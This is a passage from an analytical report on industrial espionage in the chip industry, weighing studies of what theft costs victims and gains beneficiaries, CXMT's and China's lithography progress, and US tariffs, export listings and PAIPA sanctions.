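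Two further studies appeared in 2024. Filippo Curti and colleagues, in *Corporate Espionage and Innovation*, examined how 52 thefts affected victims' innovation. Alexander Michaelides and colleagues, in *The Value of Trade Secrets*, used victims' market value to infer what the secrets stolen in 72 incidents were worth. Each study looked at one outcome, and Kao and Tadepalli argue that their own use of failed thefts gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Kao and Tadepalli also searched the sources from which Michaelides and colleagues drew their cases. Because the studies share so many prosecutions, agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples.

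### Why the results differ

Timing explains part of the gap. In Kao and Tadepalli's data, the public learned of a theft a median of 2.2 years after it began. By then investors may have seen the victim's sales weaken and marked down its shares without knowing why. The two economists also found abnormal share-price losses of 20% to 30% in the two years after a theft began. The announcement brought a loss of about 4% within a week, though with a wide margin of error, and roughly 20% over the next two years.

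Small errors in estimating a share's normal return add up over such long periods. If a researcher overestimates it by 0.04 percentage points a day, the error reaches 20% over 500 trading days, or about two years, compared with less than half a percent over 11 days. The long-run losses could therefore be real, or they could come largely from such an error.

Investors also know little about most thefts. Charges may not name the victim and seldom reveal how valuable the secret was or whether anyone can use it. The news can be good for the victim, because an arrest may mean that the secret is safe and shows that somebody thought it worth stealing. Share prices seem to respond when the news is clearer. *Economic Outcomes of Corporate Espionage*, a study of 137 trade-secret lawsuits, reports gains around favourable court decisions and losses around unfavourable ones, though investors may also be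 reacting to news about damages and legal costs.

The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a share-price study measures the cost the market expects, which may differ from the actual cost. If Kao and Tadepalli are right about revenue, investors have underestimated the cost. That is possible, given how little executives tell them, but if they did so repeatedly, they would be passing up an easy profit.

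The choice of cases explains less of the difference. About half of the thefts in the share-price study had no foreign beneficiary, but those with one moved prices hardly more than the rest. The study also includes failed attempts. If a quarter of the events were failures with no effect, an average loss of 4% from the successful thefts would show up as 3%, still far above what Searle and Vivian found.

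Both studies, however, include only thefts that were detected and made public, which can bias the results in either direction. A firm is more likely to discover a theft when a rival starts selling a suspiciously similar product, as Avago did when a former boss recognised its technology in Tianjin. Detected thefts would therefore tend to be more harmful than typical ones. But some firms in the comparison group have surely lost secrets without knowing it, which makes the measured effect too small. If the true effect is a 40% fall and one comparison firm in five had suffered it unnoticed, the measured fall would be only about 34%. Neither bias would reduce the total losses from theft, and Kao and Tadepalli do not claim to have measured that total or the effect of the average theft.

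Finally, some of the victims' decline probably had other causes. The typical victim in Kao and Tadepalli's data had annual revenue of around $3 billion, if the accounts are in millions of dollars, as is usual. A 40% fall would cost it $1.2 billion a year. The typical stolen secret in Searle and Vivian's data was worth $2.7 million, judging by court documents and sentences. Courts may badly undervalue secrets, and a few were worth billions, but these facts probably don't explain such a large gap. Many victims also sell hundreds of products, and one stolen formula is unlikely to cost DuPont or General Electric 40% of its sales.

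Thieves mostly target industry leaders, which might also fall back for ordinary reasons. Kao and Tadepalli found that firms did not tend to decline after becoming leaders. But they counted from the date a firm took the lead, often years before the theft, so their result does not rule out a decline that began around the time of the theft. An engineer who sees trouble coming is more likely to look for another job and take company files.

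A serious theft probably reduces the victim's sales, but by less than 40% for most firms. The evidence that victims then cut their research is suggestive, but weaker than the headline figure implies.

### What a study of chip firms would need

A study of the chip industry alone would first need enough cases, and the number available depends heavily on how researchers define the industry and the offence. *The Effects of Foreign IP Theft on U.S. Firms and Innovation*, a set of conference slides by Glennon, Gross and Sheer (2021), lists 243 cases between 1996 and 2020. Keeping only publicly traded American firms that held patents left 62 victims, about half of them in semiconductors. That is about 30 chip firms, compared with 10 attacks in Kao and Tadepalli's count.

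Some of those cases may not be thefts. Glennon and colleagues open with two engineers at NetLogic, a chip designer, whom prosecutors accused of using its secrets to found a company and seek Chinese government money. A 2009 trial ended without a conviction. American records also omit most of the thefts from Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. Researchers would have to add Korean and Taiwanese cases, along with failed attempts such as the plan to base a Chinese company on TSMC's 21 documents.

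With so few victims, studying each one closely is more useful than averaging across them. Glennon and colleagues tried synthetic control, a method that builds a stand-in for the victim out of several other firms. If a mix of 50% firm A, 30% firm B and 20% firm C matches the victim's research spending for the ten years before the theft, the gap between the victim and the mix afterwards is the estimated effect. They compared visa applications for foreign staff, the location of inventors and the length of patent claims. Firms responded in such different ways that the researchers suspected there was no general pattern.

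The method works only if the theft does not affect the comparison firms, which is a serious problem in the memory industry. If Samsung's recipe helped CXMT produce cheap DRAM, prices would fall for Micron and SK Hynix as well. A stand-in for Samsung built from those two would decline along with it, and the study would show little harm even though the theft hurt all three. Researchers might do better with firms that make other kinds of chips, but those firms have different customers and go through different downturns.

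A company's total research spending is also too broad a measure, because a chip maker could keep its budget steady while cancelling a process node or moving money from DRAM to HBM. Researchers would need to know when each firm started and finished each node, how quickly its yields rose, and which projects it dropped. Companies guard that information almost as closely as their recipes, so a government would probably have to collect it in confidence.

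They would also have to separate the effects of theft from those of government action, which often follows soon after. In Micron's case, the United States had cut Jinhua off from American equipment within weeks of the indictment, so any change in Micron's research after 2018 could reflect the loss of its secrets, the removal of a future competitor, or the boom and bust of the memory market.

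## What the beneficiaries gained

A victim's falling sales do not measure the beneficiary's gain, and China's exports did not rise after the successful thefts in Kao and Tadepalli's data. The best evidence of a gain comes from East Germany, whose spies collected industrial secrets in the West for decades and kept a database of what they sent home. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War.

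### East Germany's spies and its factories

Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the communist bloc, so East Germany had few legal ways to get it. Its security ministry, the Stasi, recruited engineers and other employees at companies such as IBM, Siemens and Texas Instruments. Stasi staff recorded when each report arrived, who had sent it and a few keywords, then passed it to state-owned companies and laboratories that might use it.

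Glitz and Meyersson (2016) explained their method at length in an earlier draft with the same title. They assigned the 2,000 commonest keywords to industries wherever they could, which linked about 151,600 reports to at least one of 16 sectors. Almost two-thirds of those reports concerned computers, electronics and office machines. For each sector they also estimated total factor productivity, the output that a sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital, in both countries between 1970 and 1989. Their main equation is:

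G(j,t+3) − G(j,t) = ρ × R(j,t) + η × P(j,t) − θ × G(j,t) + λ(j) + π(t) + ε(j,t)

G(j,t) is the productivity gap in sector j in year t, the logarithm of West German productivity minus the logarithm of East German productivity. R is the number of reports received over the previous three years for every million euros of East German output. P is the difference between the two countries' patent applications, also relative to output. The constant λ(j) accounts for lasting differences between sectors, π(t) for anything that affected every sector at once, and ε for whatever the equation does not explain. A negative ρ means that spying narrowed the gap or slowed its growth.

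Based on the 2016 estimate of ρ (−0.047), an increase of one standard deviation, or 1.4 reports per million euros, reduced the gap by about 6.6 percentage points over three years. ITIF, the Washington think tank that published Tromblay's study, gives 7.3 points for the published version.

The Stasi may have concentrated on industries that the government already expected to catch up or fall behind, which would distort the estimate. The two economists therefore first used only the flow of reports they would have expected from informants already active in 1970. Then they looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or feared arrest. Both methods gave larger estimates of the effect. The spying had no measurable effect on West German productivity, probably because companies in the two countries seldom competed for the same customers. CXMT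 does compete with Samsung, so we can infer little from the East German results about the harm to a company in Samsung's position.

On the 2016 figures, East German industry was about 35% as productive as West Germany's in 1989, and a 13.3% reduction would have left it at about 30%. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the published result as a gain, with spying keeping productivity about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, worth roughly €10 billion a year. However, the 2016 draft estimated that productivity would have been only about 5% lower without spying, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the method.

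The Stasi's own figures varied even more. A former head of its scientific department put the benefit at more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year by the late 1980s, but the historian Kristie Macrakis found internal estimates of about 75 million marks saved on research.

Most of the reports were probably of little use. The Stasi began grading them in 1980, and only 2.8% of those it graded received the top mark. In the 2016 estimates, one top-grade report narrowed the gap about 60 times as much as an average report. The grades are a rough guide, because reports graded low also seemed to help more than those graded in the middle. Still, the finding suggests that one complete process recipe could be worth more to a chip maker than many hacked emails.

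Spying also helped most where East Germany was already close to the frontier. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the initial gap. A report had about 12 times as much effect in the group with the smallest gap as in the one with the largest. This fits the theory of absorptive capacity, since engineers who are almost as advanced as the leader can understand what the spies send them.

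Electronics, the sector most like chip making, was among those where East Germany was furthest behind. West German productivity in electronics was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989, despite nearly 100,000 intelligence reports. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), a working paper, estimates that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without spying, so spying slowed the growth of the gap but did not close it.

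### Did spying replace East German research?

The 2016 draft also found that sectors that received more reports later applied for fewer patents. A one-standard-deviation increase in reports was associated with about 0.14 fewer patent applications per million euros of output, nearly half the average of 0.31. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, because an engineer who adapts a stolen computer design may do a lot of research without inventing anything patentable.

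Two economists simulated what would have happened if East Germany had stopped spying and done more research instead. The extra research would have made up for about a quarter of the productivity lost by not spying. Spying therefore left industry better off overall, even though it displaced some research.

It is less clear how much weight they now give this finding. It appears in the abstract of the 2016 draft but not in the abstracts of the 2017 version or the published article. They still wrote in the 2017 introduction that spying tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. Leaving the finding out of the abstract does not mean they withdrew it, but it is no longer one of their headline results.

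In a news article reposted by OODA Loop, Meyersson calls espionage "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader. In the same article, Macrakis says East German spying reached its limits in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the country turned to advanced computing and tried to make a new generation of memory chip. The Diplomat (2017) reports that stolen technology often led Soviet engineers to dead ends too.

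Hünermund and Hipp (2024) traced more than 25,000 East German inventors after the Berlin Wall fell. Those in fields that had benefited from spying were more likely to keep inventing after reunification. Working with Western technology may have taught them skills they could use later. But the Stasi concentrated on fields such as electronics and chemicals, where West German employers may have had more jobs for inventors anyway.

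### CXMT's growth and its high-bandwidth memory

East German companies had few foreign suppliers and little competition. A Chinese chip maker can buy most of its machines abroad, hire foreign-trained engineers and sell to a huge domestic market. This gives it more ways to turn a stolen recipe into a product, and also more ways to succeed without stealing.

CXMT had no research facilities when it was founded, according to Jeon's testimony. It has since become a large company. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that 2026 has been a record year for both CXMT and YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage. Memory has been scarce, which raises prices for every maker, so high sales alone would not show that CXMT's technology had improved.

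CXMT's LPDDR6, a low-power memory for mobile devices, is already in a flagship smartphone, according to *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. The article calls this one of the first commercial uses of LPDDR6. The recipe in the Korean cases was for 18-nanometre DRAM, which Samsung had developed by 2016, so CXMT must have found the methods for LPDDR6 through its own research, later hiring, or undiscovered leaks.

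CXMT also obtained technology lawfully. In 2019 it licensed and bought DRAM patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. A patent licence mainly gives a company the right to sell its products without being sued, but CXMT has said it also acquired a large archive of Qimonda's technical documents. These could have taught its engineers a good deal about DRAM, but they were about a decade old and so would not have supplied an up-to-date process.

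The city government of Hefei, where CXMT is based, financed most of the original project. CXMT began with a stolen recipe but went on to spend heavily on research. Its 2025 prospectus for a stock-market listing reports about 19 billion yuan of research spending between 2022 and mid-2025, a third of its revenue. The share is high partly because revenue was still small in 2022 and 2023.

AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which is a harder test for CXMT because the known thefts did not cover how to stack it. HardverFokusz's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a Hungarian article based on a Reuters report, says CXMT began trial production of a recent generation, HBM3E, in August and planned to start mass production at the end of the year. It reports that the memory performs more like the previous generation, HBM3, and that only about 20% of the stacks work. *CXMT to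 start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) puts the yield at 20% to 30%.

The Hungarian report also divides the yield into two stages. About 30% of the DRAM chips work, and about 70% of the finished stacks do:

0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

To assemble 70% of its eight-layer stacks correctly, CXMT needs a success rate of about 96% for each layer, since 0.956⁸ is about 0.70. That is demanding for a newcomer, but CXMT loses more of its output earlier, when it makes the chips, and a stolen recipe for an older kind of DRAM evidently has not solved that problem.

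The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* says that even small quantities of HBM3E could ease one of the main constraints on Chinese AI processors. In late November, Downing reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

### The lithography prototype in Shenzhen

Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, Chinese chip makers have to print fine patterns on older machines, which takes more steps. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a secret government project in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine fills almost an entire factory floor. By December 2025 it was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip.

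Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that former ASML engineers had built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's, and that this would have been almost impossible without them. The engineers included recently retired, Chinese-born staff, some of whom worked under false names. Since 2019 China has offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses that start at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

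The project also took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while cameras film their desks.

Such hiring and reverse engineering are generally lawful, though ASML's contracts require former employees to keep its secrets. Some engineers in the project may have broken their contracts or disclosed trade secrets, but Reuters could not determine whether anyone had taken legal action against them, and nobody has publicly produced stolen documents from the project. The prototype is therefore better evidence of what experienced engineers can pass on than of what theft can achieve.

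The machine's main weakness is its optics, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that the prototype had still made no chips by August 2026. In October, WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, had confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography. That month a separate Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates is three to five years from mass production. ASML's first machines for volume production had light sources of about 250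 watts, so each exposure at 15 watts would take about 17 times as long.

Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially useful EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China's announcements of EUV progress may be meant to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Ahn recalls that several years ago China announced a machine that uses an older kind of light, but has not heard of any factory using it for mass production.

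Another way to learn about EUV would be to obtain a complete ASML machine. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected one had reached China. ASML had told Reuters that it had never sold one to a customer there. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that people ridiculed the rumour and that China's access to older lithography machines was also tightening.

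China is further along with those older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that a Shanghai company delivered its first five advanced ones for testing in factories. China makes five lithography machines a year and ASML makes 130, according to James. Even China's flagship machine depends on lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to the Financial Times, cited in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026).

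### Huawei's AI chips

Huawei designs China's best-known AI accelerators. It makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

Reuters' sources said export restrictions had limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Huawei has begun shipping its own HBM without naming the company that makes it, according to Downing.

None of the court cases described earlier links Huawei's accelerators to stolen designs. Better designs would do little to relieve shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity.

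### Weighing the explanations

The evidence that theft helped is strongest for CXMT's first DRAM process, though courts have not heard all the cases. For the EUV prototype, the evidence points to hiring. Theft and hiring are hard to separate, since CXMT recruited the people who allegedly brought it Samsung's recipe.

Imported machines were probably essential. If Chinese companies make only about five lithography machines a year, CXMT must have relied on foreign ones for nearly all of its expansion. Jinhua's failure after losing access to American equipment also suggests that imports were essential. Chinese suppliers do better with other types of machines, and James notes their strength in etching and in depositing thin layers of material.

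State money alone cannot explain success, since Jinhua had it too, but it can keep a company in business while its yields are low. Large companies can provide similar support. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes Huawei backing lithography suppliers and introducing them to chip makers such as SMIC.

Export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to buy chipmaking machines, but they also give domestic suppliers customers who cannot buy elsewhere. Hess links CXMT's decision to produce HBM3E despite low yields to the memory shortage in China. A buyer who could freely purchase SK Hynix's stacks would have little reason to accept CXMT's early ones.

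Export controls may also make theft more worthwhile. In the 2016 draft, East German spying had more effect in sectors where the country imported less than West Germany, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The embargo blocked the ordinary ways of learning, so East Germany had fewer alternatives to stolen information.

I would rank imported machines and state support first, because CXMT could not have grown without them, while hiring and theft mainly affected how quickly it got started.

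### Documents without people, and people without documents

Sceptics think stolen documents are of little use without tacit knowledge. The EUV project needed ASML veterans even though it had real components to study, and TSMC struggled to start a fab in Arizona despite having its own documents. CXMT took seven years to mass-produce Samsung's generation of DRAM, although it had both the recipe and former Samsung staff.

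A stolen recipe can shorten the search for manufacturing settings that work. Suppose a process has 600 steps and engineers must try 20 settings for each, or 12,000 trials in all. If the recipe gives them a good starting point, five trials a step might be enough, or 3,000 in all. A fab that runs ten trials a day would then finish in about ten months instead of more than three years. These numbers are invented, and in a real fab a change to one step can upset another, but a company could save years this way and still need skilled engineers for thousands of trials.

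Those years are valuable because each generation of chips soon goes out of date. The latecomer in the earlier example earned $1 billion a year for eight years, which was worth $5.3 billion at the start. If it began selling two years later and the market ended on the same date, its income would be worth $3.6 billion.

A latecomer benefits from knowing that a method works, even without secret documents. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines went on sale only in 2019. If the Shenzhen project succeeds by 2030, it will have gone from prototype to chips in about five years. Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China has the advantage of not starting from zero. Much of the time saved would come from published research, hired engineers and second-hand parts.

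### Replacement at first, then research

In East Germany, spying probably replaced some research while still raising productivity. At CXMT, the stolen recipe seems to have first replaced a development programme that the company had neither the laboratories nor the experience to run. The staff and factory the company built around that process then seem to have given it a base for its own research, on which it spent heavily. Theft therefore seems to have helped domestic development of memory chips, but only because money, machines and experienced staff were available to use what was stolen.

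It is unclear how CXMT would have developed without Samsung's recipe. It might have reached the same point a few years later using Qimonda's documents and lawful hiring, or Chinese officials might have backed a company that developed its own process. It is also impossible to know how much research CXMT would have done in its early years. China's chip industry has nevertheless moved beyond simple copying, and companies such as Huawei now have secrets that their own former engineers want to steal.

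The evidence that theft helped is much weaker for lithography and AI accelerators. China's remaining problems in these areas include making precise optics, powerful light sources and enough high-bandwidth memory. Solving them requires long manufacturing practice, which stolen files would probably shorten less than they shortened CXMT's first attempt at DRAM.

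## How theft became a ground for trade and industrial policy

Since 2018 the United States has responded to alleged technology theft with tariffs, export bans and sanctions, while Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have tightened their control of chip know-how at home. Some of these measures require a government to allege a particular theft, but for others officials cite theft as one of many complaints, and the measure would still stand without it.

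### The 2018 findings on China

In August 2017 the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 into how China obtains foreign technology. Section 301 allows tariffs in response to a foreign government's practices if they are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce. USTR published its findings in March 2018.

USTR's *Section 301 Investigation Fact Sheet* summarises four complaints. China pressed American companies to hand over technology, chiefly by requiring foreign investors in some industries to form joint ventures with Chinese partners. Its licensing rules kept American firms from negotiating market terms. The state steered investment and takeovers abroad to acquire technology, and it conducted or supported hacking of American companies to obtain their business information.

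Only the hacking is theft in the legal sense, because in the other cases the owner consented.

USTR's evidence varied by allegation. On licensing, it could cite China's published regulations, one of which made the foreign licensor liable if the technology infringed someone else's rights. On joint ventures, it relied on complaints from companies, many of which stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. On hacking, it used indictments and reports by security companies. In 2014, for example, the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for allegedly hacking makers of nuclear plants, metals and solar panels. None of the officers has stood trial. USTR discussed chips mainly in the chapter on takeovers, because Chinese state funds had been buying foreign chip companies.

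A team of government economists put the damage at $50 billion a year, the official figure behind the tariffs. Peter Navarro, a White House adviser who helped design them, called this "very conservative" because it left out cyber theft, according to Asia Times. He added that cyber theft alone cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is the scale of the disputed IP Commission estimate.

The president then ordered USTR to consider tariffs and to bring a case at the World Trade Organization, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade* (2018) explains. The case concerned the licensing rules, and China rewrote several of them in 2019. Changing rules could not settle the hacking complaint, because China denied the hacking.

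In a November 2018 update to its findings, USTR said that Chinese cyber theft had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March, according to the freight news site FreightWaves. The site also cites a security company's count of rising attacks on manufacturers. Eight months is a short time to judge a trend in secret activity, and such counts depend on what the companies detect.

### From 25% to 50%

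The first tariffs took effect in July and August 2018, with chips in the August group. They placed a 25% duty on about $50 billion of Chinese goods a year, an amount USTR chose to match its estimate of the harm. American importers paid the tariffs, which would have raised at most $12.5 billion a year.

These tariffs lapse after four years unless an American industry that benefits from them asks USTR to keep them. USTR must then review whether the foreign practice continues, whether the tariffs are working and what they cost American consumers. The first such review opened in May 2022 and lasted more than two years, according to the law firm Steptoe's *USTR Initiates Second Four-Year Review of Section 301 China Technology Transfer Tariffs* (2026). USTR kept most of the tariffs and raised those on electric vehicles, batteries, solar products and chips. The rate on Chinese chips rose from 25%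 to 50% in January 2025.

The second review opened on 6 May 2026, with deadlines in July and August for industries to ask for a continuation. Steptoe thought it "exceedingly likely" that they would ask and that USTR would agree.

Tariffs are a poor way to punish theft. A chip's tariff depends on where it was made, regardless of who developed the process. Samsung and SK Hynix, both victims of leaks to China, run memory plants there, and chips they make and package in those plants would face the same 50% tariff as CXMT's. A Chinese company that uses stolen technology to supply Chinese customers pays no tariff on those sales. Many Chinese chips also enter the United States inside other products, to which a tariff on chips does not apply.

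The tariff gives China a reason to bargain, which was its stated purpose. But China denies the hacking and would have to prove that it had stopped, so it is hard to see what would persuade USTR to withdraw that part of the case.

### The 2025 finding on chip policy

USTR began a separate investigation in December 2024 into China's efforts to dominate the chip industry. It received 26 comments and held a hearing in March 2025. China declined to hold consultations. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025), dated 23 December, concludes that China's policies are unreasonable and burden American commerce.

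USTR's argument is mostly about planning. It counts more than 100 Chinese central and local plans for chips over 25 years, with more than 170 numerical targets. China's last published market-share target was 56% of international sales and 80% of sales at home. USTR reasons that Chinese firms can gain that much only if foreign firms lose it. USTR also objects to the Communist Party's control over companies and to the dependence that results when China dominates supply. It mentions China's past restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

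"Intellectual property theft" appears once in the findings, alongside forced technology transfer in a list of advantages that also includes state finance, restricted market access, opaque regulation and low wages. USTR names no stolen secret or victim. It blames China's policies as a whole for lost sales and "chronic underinvestment" in American chip making, so the notice provides no basis for estimating how much of that underinvestment, if any, is due to theft.

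The penalty was a new tariff on 18 categories of goods, from purified silicon and blank wafers to diodes, processors and memory chips. The rate is 0% until 23 June 2027, when it will rise to a level that USTR must announce at least 30 days in advance. The new tariff is added to the existing 50% tariff from an older action.

The delay is more consistent with a negotiation than with an emergency. The American and Chinese presidents had agreed to a trade truce less than two months earlier, and by setting a date for the tariff but no rate, Washington could retain the threat without breaking the truce.

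### Jinhua and the Entity List

The Commerce Department can act against a single company by putting it on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018), the rule that listed Fujian Jinhua, describes the procedure. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. To add a company, they must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it is involved in activities contrary to national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

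The listing took effect on 30 October 2018. From then on, every shipment to Jinhua of goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needed a licence, and officials would deny applications by default.

The rule does not mention theft or Micron. The U.S. Department of Commerce came closer in its press release, *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018). The department said that Jinhua was about to complete a large DRAM plant whose output, "in light of the likely U.S.-origin technology", threatened the long-term survival of American firms that supplied memory for military systems. The Register (2018) noted at the time that the department had not directly mentioned the dispute with Micron.

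Prosecutors obtained their indictment of Jinhua in September but did not announce it until 1 November, two days after the company's listing on national-security grounds took effect. Officials who voted on the listing probably knew of the theft charges.

The ban affected Jinhua immediately. The company had built up a staff of about 1,000 in little more than two years, and its pilot line could produce 5,000 usable wafers a month, according to Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). Engineers from ASML and the American equipment maker KLA-Tencor were on the factory floor, showing Jinhua's staff how to use the machines. Applied Materials' staff left on the day of the ban. According to the same report, as carried by the South China Morning Post, the plant cost $6 billion and Jinhua had been within months of its deadline for full-scale production.

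Caixin Global's *Taiwan Chipmaker Halts Partnership With Mainland Peer Under U.S. Ban* (2018) reported that UMC paused its development work for Jinhua within days of the ban. By early 2019, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua had gone home. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* cites a Financial Times report that production would stop by March because Jinhua was running out of imported materials.

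Jinhua had finished a building and bought many of its machines before the export ban, but it could not continue without outside help. It needed the suppliers' engineers to adjust and repair the equipment, and UMC's engineers to finish the manufacturing process. The ban cut off both, which a fine could not have done.

The listing required only reasonable cause to believe there was a risk, so Jinhua's acquittal in 2024 did not undo the ban.

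### A sanctions law for trade-secret theft

The *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (U.S. Congress, 2023), or PAIPA, created a penalty that depends directly on theft. It became law on 5 January 2023 and requires the president to report every year on foreign people and companies that have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must also pose a serious threat to American security or foreign policy, or to the country's economy or financial system.

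The law also requires the president to name anyone who gave the theft significant financial, material or technological support, any entity that a named party owns or controls, and the chief executives and directors of named companies. "Knowingly" includes cases where a person should have known, so a company that chose not to ask where its new employee's files came from could be named.

A company named under the law faces at least five of twelve penalties, which include freezing its property, putting it on the Entity List, cutting it off from American banks and barring Americans from investing in it. A named individual has their property frozen and is banned from entering the country. The president can waive the penalties in the national interest, and the law expires after seven years, in January 2030. It does not authorise restrictions on imports of goods, so the government cannot use it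 to keep out chips made with stolen secrets.

The table compares what American officials or courts must decide before they can use each measure.

| Measure | Who decides | What they must find | Must there be a theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction under section 1832 | Jury or judge | Theft, an attempt or a conspiracy, beyond reasonable doubt | No, an attempt or conspiracy is enough |
| Section 301 tariff | USTR | A foreign government's practice that is unfair and burdens American commerce | No |
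| Entity List | Committee of officials | Reasonable cause to believe in a security or foreign-policy risk | No |
| PAIPA sanctions | President | Significant theft and a serious threat from it | Yes |

Lawyers saw problems with PAIPA early on. Morgan Lewis' *Are US Intellectual Property-Based Sanctions Imminent* (2024) raised the questions of how much proof of theft the government would need and whether a court would have to find the theft first. Law360's *Parties Will Face Barriers Challenging Trade Secret Sanctions* (2023) noted that the act has no procedure for a listed company to contest the finding. In an ordinary lawsuit, the defendant can argue that the information was not secret or that it had a right to use it.

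The government did not use the law for more than three years, and the first case had nothing to do with chips. On 24 February 2026 the State Department sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian broker of hacking tools, and two companies, although the law's Senate sponsors had been thinking mainly of China. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor, had stolen eight components of such tools and sold them to a Russian broker. The Treasury identified that broker as Zelenyuk's firm. A court had sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison.

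The second use concerned AI hardware. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up that Linwei Ding founded after copying Google's files, and the investor MiraclePlus. It also sanctioned two venture funds that MiraclePlus manages and a company that one of the funds owns, according to Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the Treasury's notice, lists five penalties on the funds, the minimum the law requires. The government froze their property and prohibited transactions with them, barred large loans from American banks, blocked foreign-exchange dealings, blocked bank transfers, and stopped Americans from making significant investments in them. The Russian broker's companies received the same five penalties. The government could also have added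 the funds to the Entity List, but the notice does not include that penalty. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that others have until 19 January 2027 to wind up certain dealings.

The dates complicate the case against Zhisuan. PAIPA covers only thefts since 5 January 2023, but Ding began uploading files in May 2022. He finished on 2 May 2023, around the time he was setting up the company, so Zhisuan could hardly have taken part in most of the copying. The State Department used the law's full phrase, that Zhisuan had "engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft, and "benefitted from" fits better. MiraclePlus's connection is less direct. It put seed money into Zhisuan after Ding had uploaded the files, and the department treated this as support connected to the theft.

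The trial showed little harm, so it is also debatable whether the theft was "significant". In the department's view, theft of such technology threatens American jobs and investment regardless of what a particular thief achieves.

Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts depended on whether he meant to help China's government, but sanctions under PAIPA don't require proof of that intent. PAIPA also lets the government penalise a venture fund for backing a founder who used stolen trade secrets. If this deters Chinese investors, engineers who arrive with a former employer's files may find it harder to raise money. The investors may equally decide to avoid American banks.

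The government has used the act twice so far, both times after a criminal conviction, although the act does not require one. A conviction largely settles whether a theft took place, so the government may have picked cases where a legal challenge would be weakest.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA) would not have applied to the largest memory-chip cases because it covers only thefts from 2023 onward. Engineers took Micron's files years earlier, and CXMT allegedly got Samsung's recipe before 2023 too. The act also does not protect Samsung, which is a Korean company.

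### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the main American subsidy law for chips, set aside $39 billion for factories in the United States and gave chip makers a 25% tax credit on their investment in plants. Its supporters mostly cited concerns about the supply of chips. According to the industry's trade association, the American share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity had fallen from 37% in 1990 to about 12% in 2020. A shortage during the pandemic had halted car factories, and nearly all the most advanced chips came from Taiwan, which China claims.

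Chip manufacturing moved to Taiwan and South Korea largely because governments there supported it and TSMC became very good at it, not because of theft. American designers were glad to be TSMC's customers.

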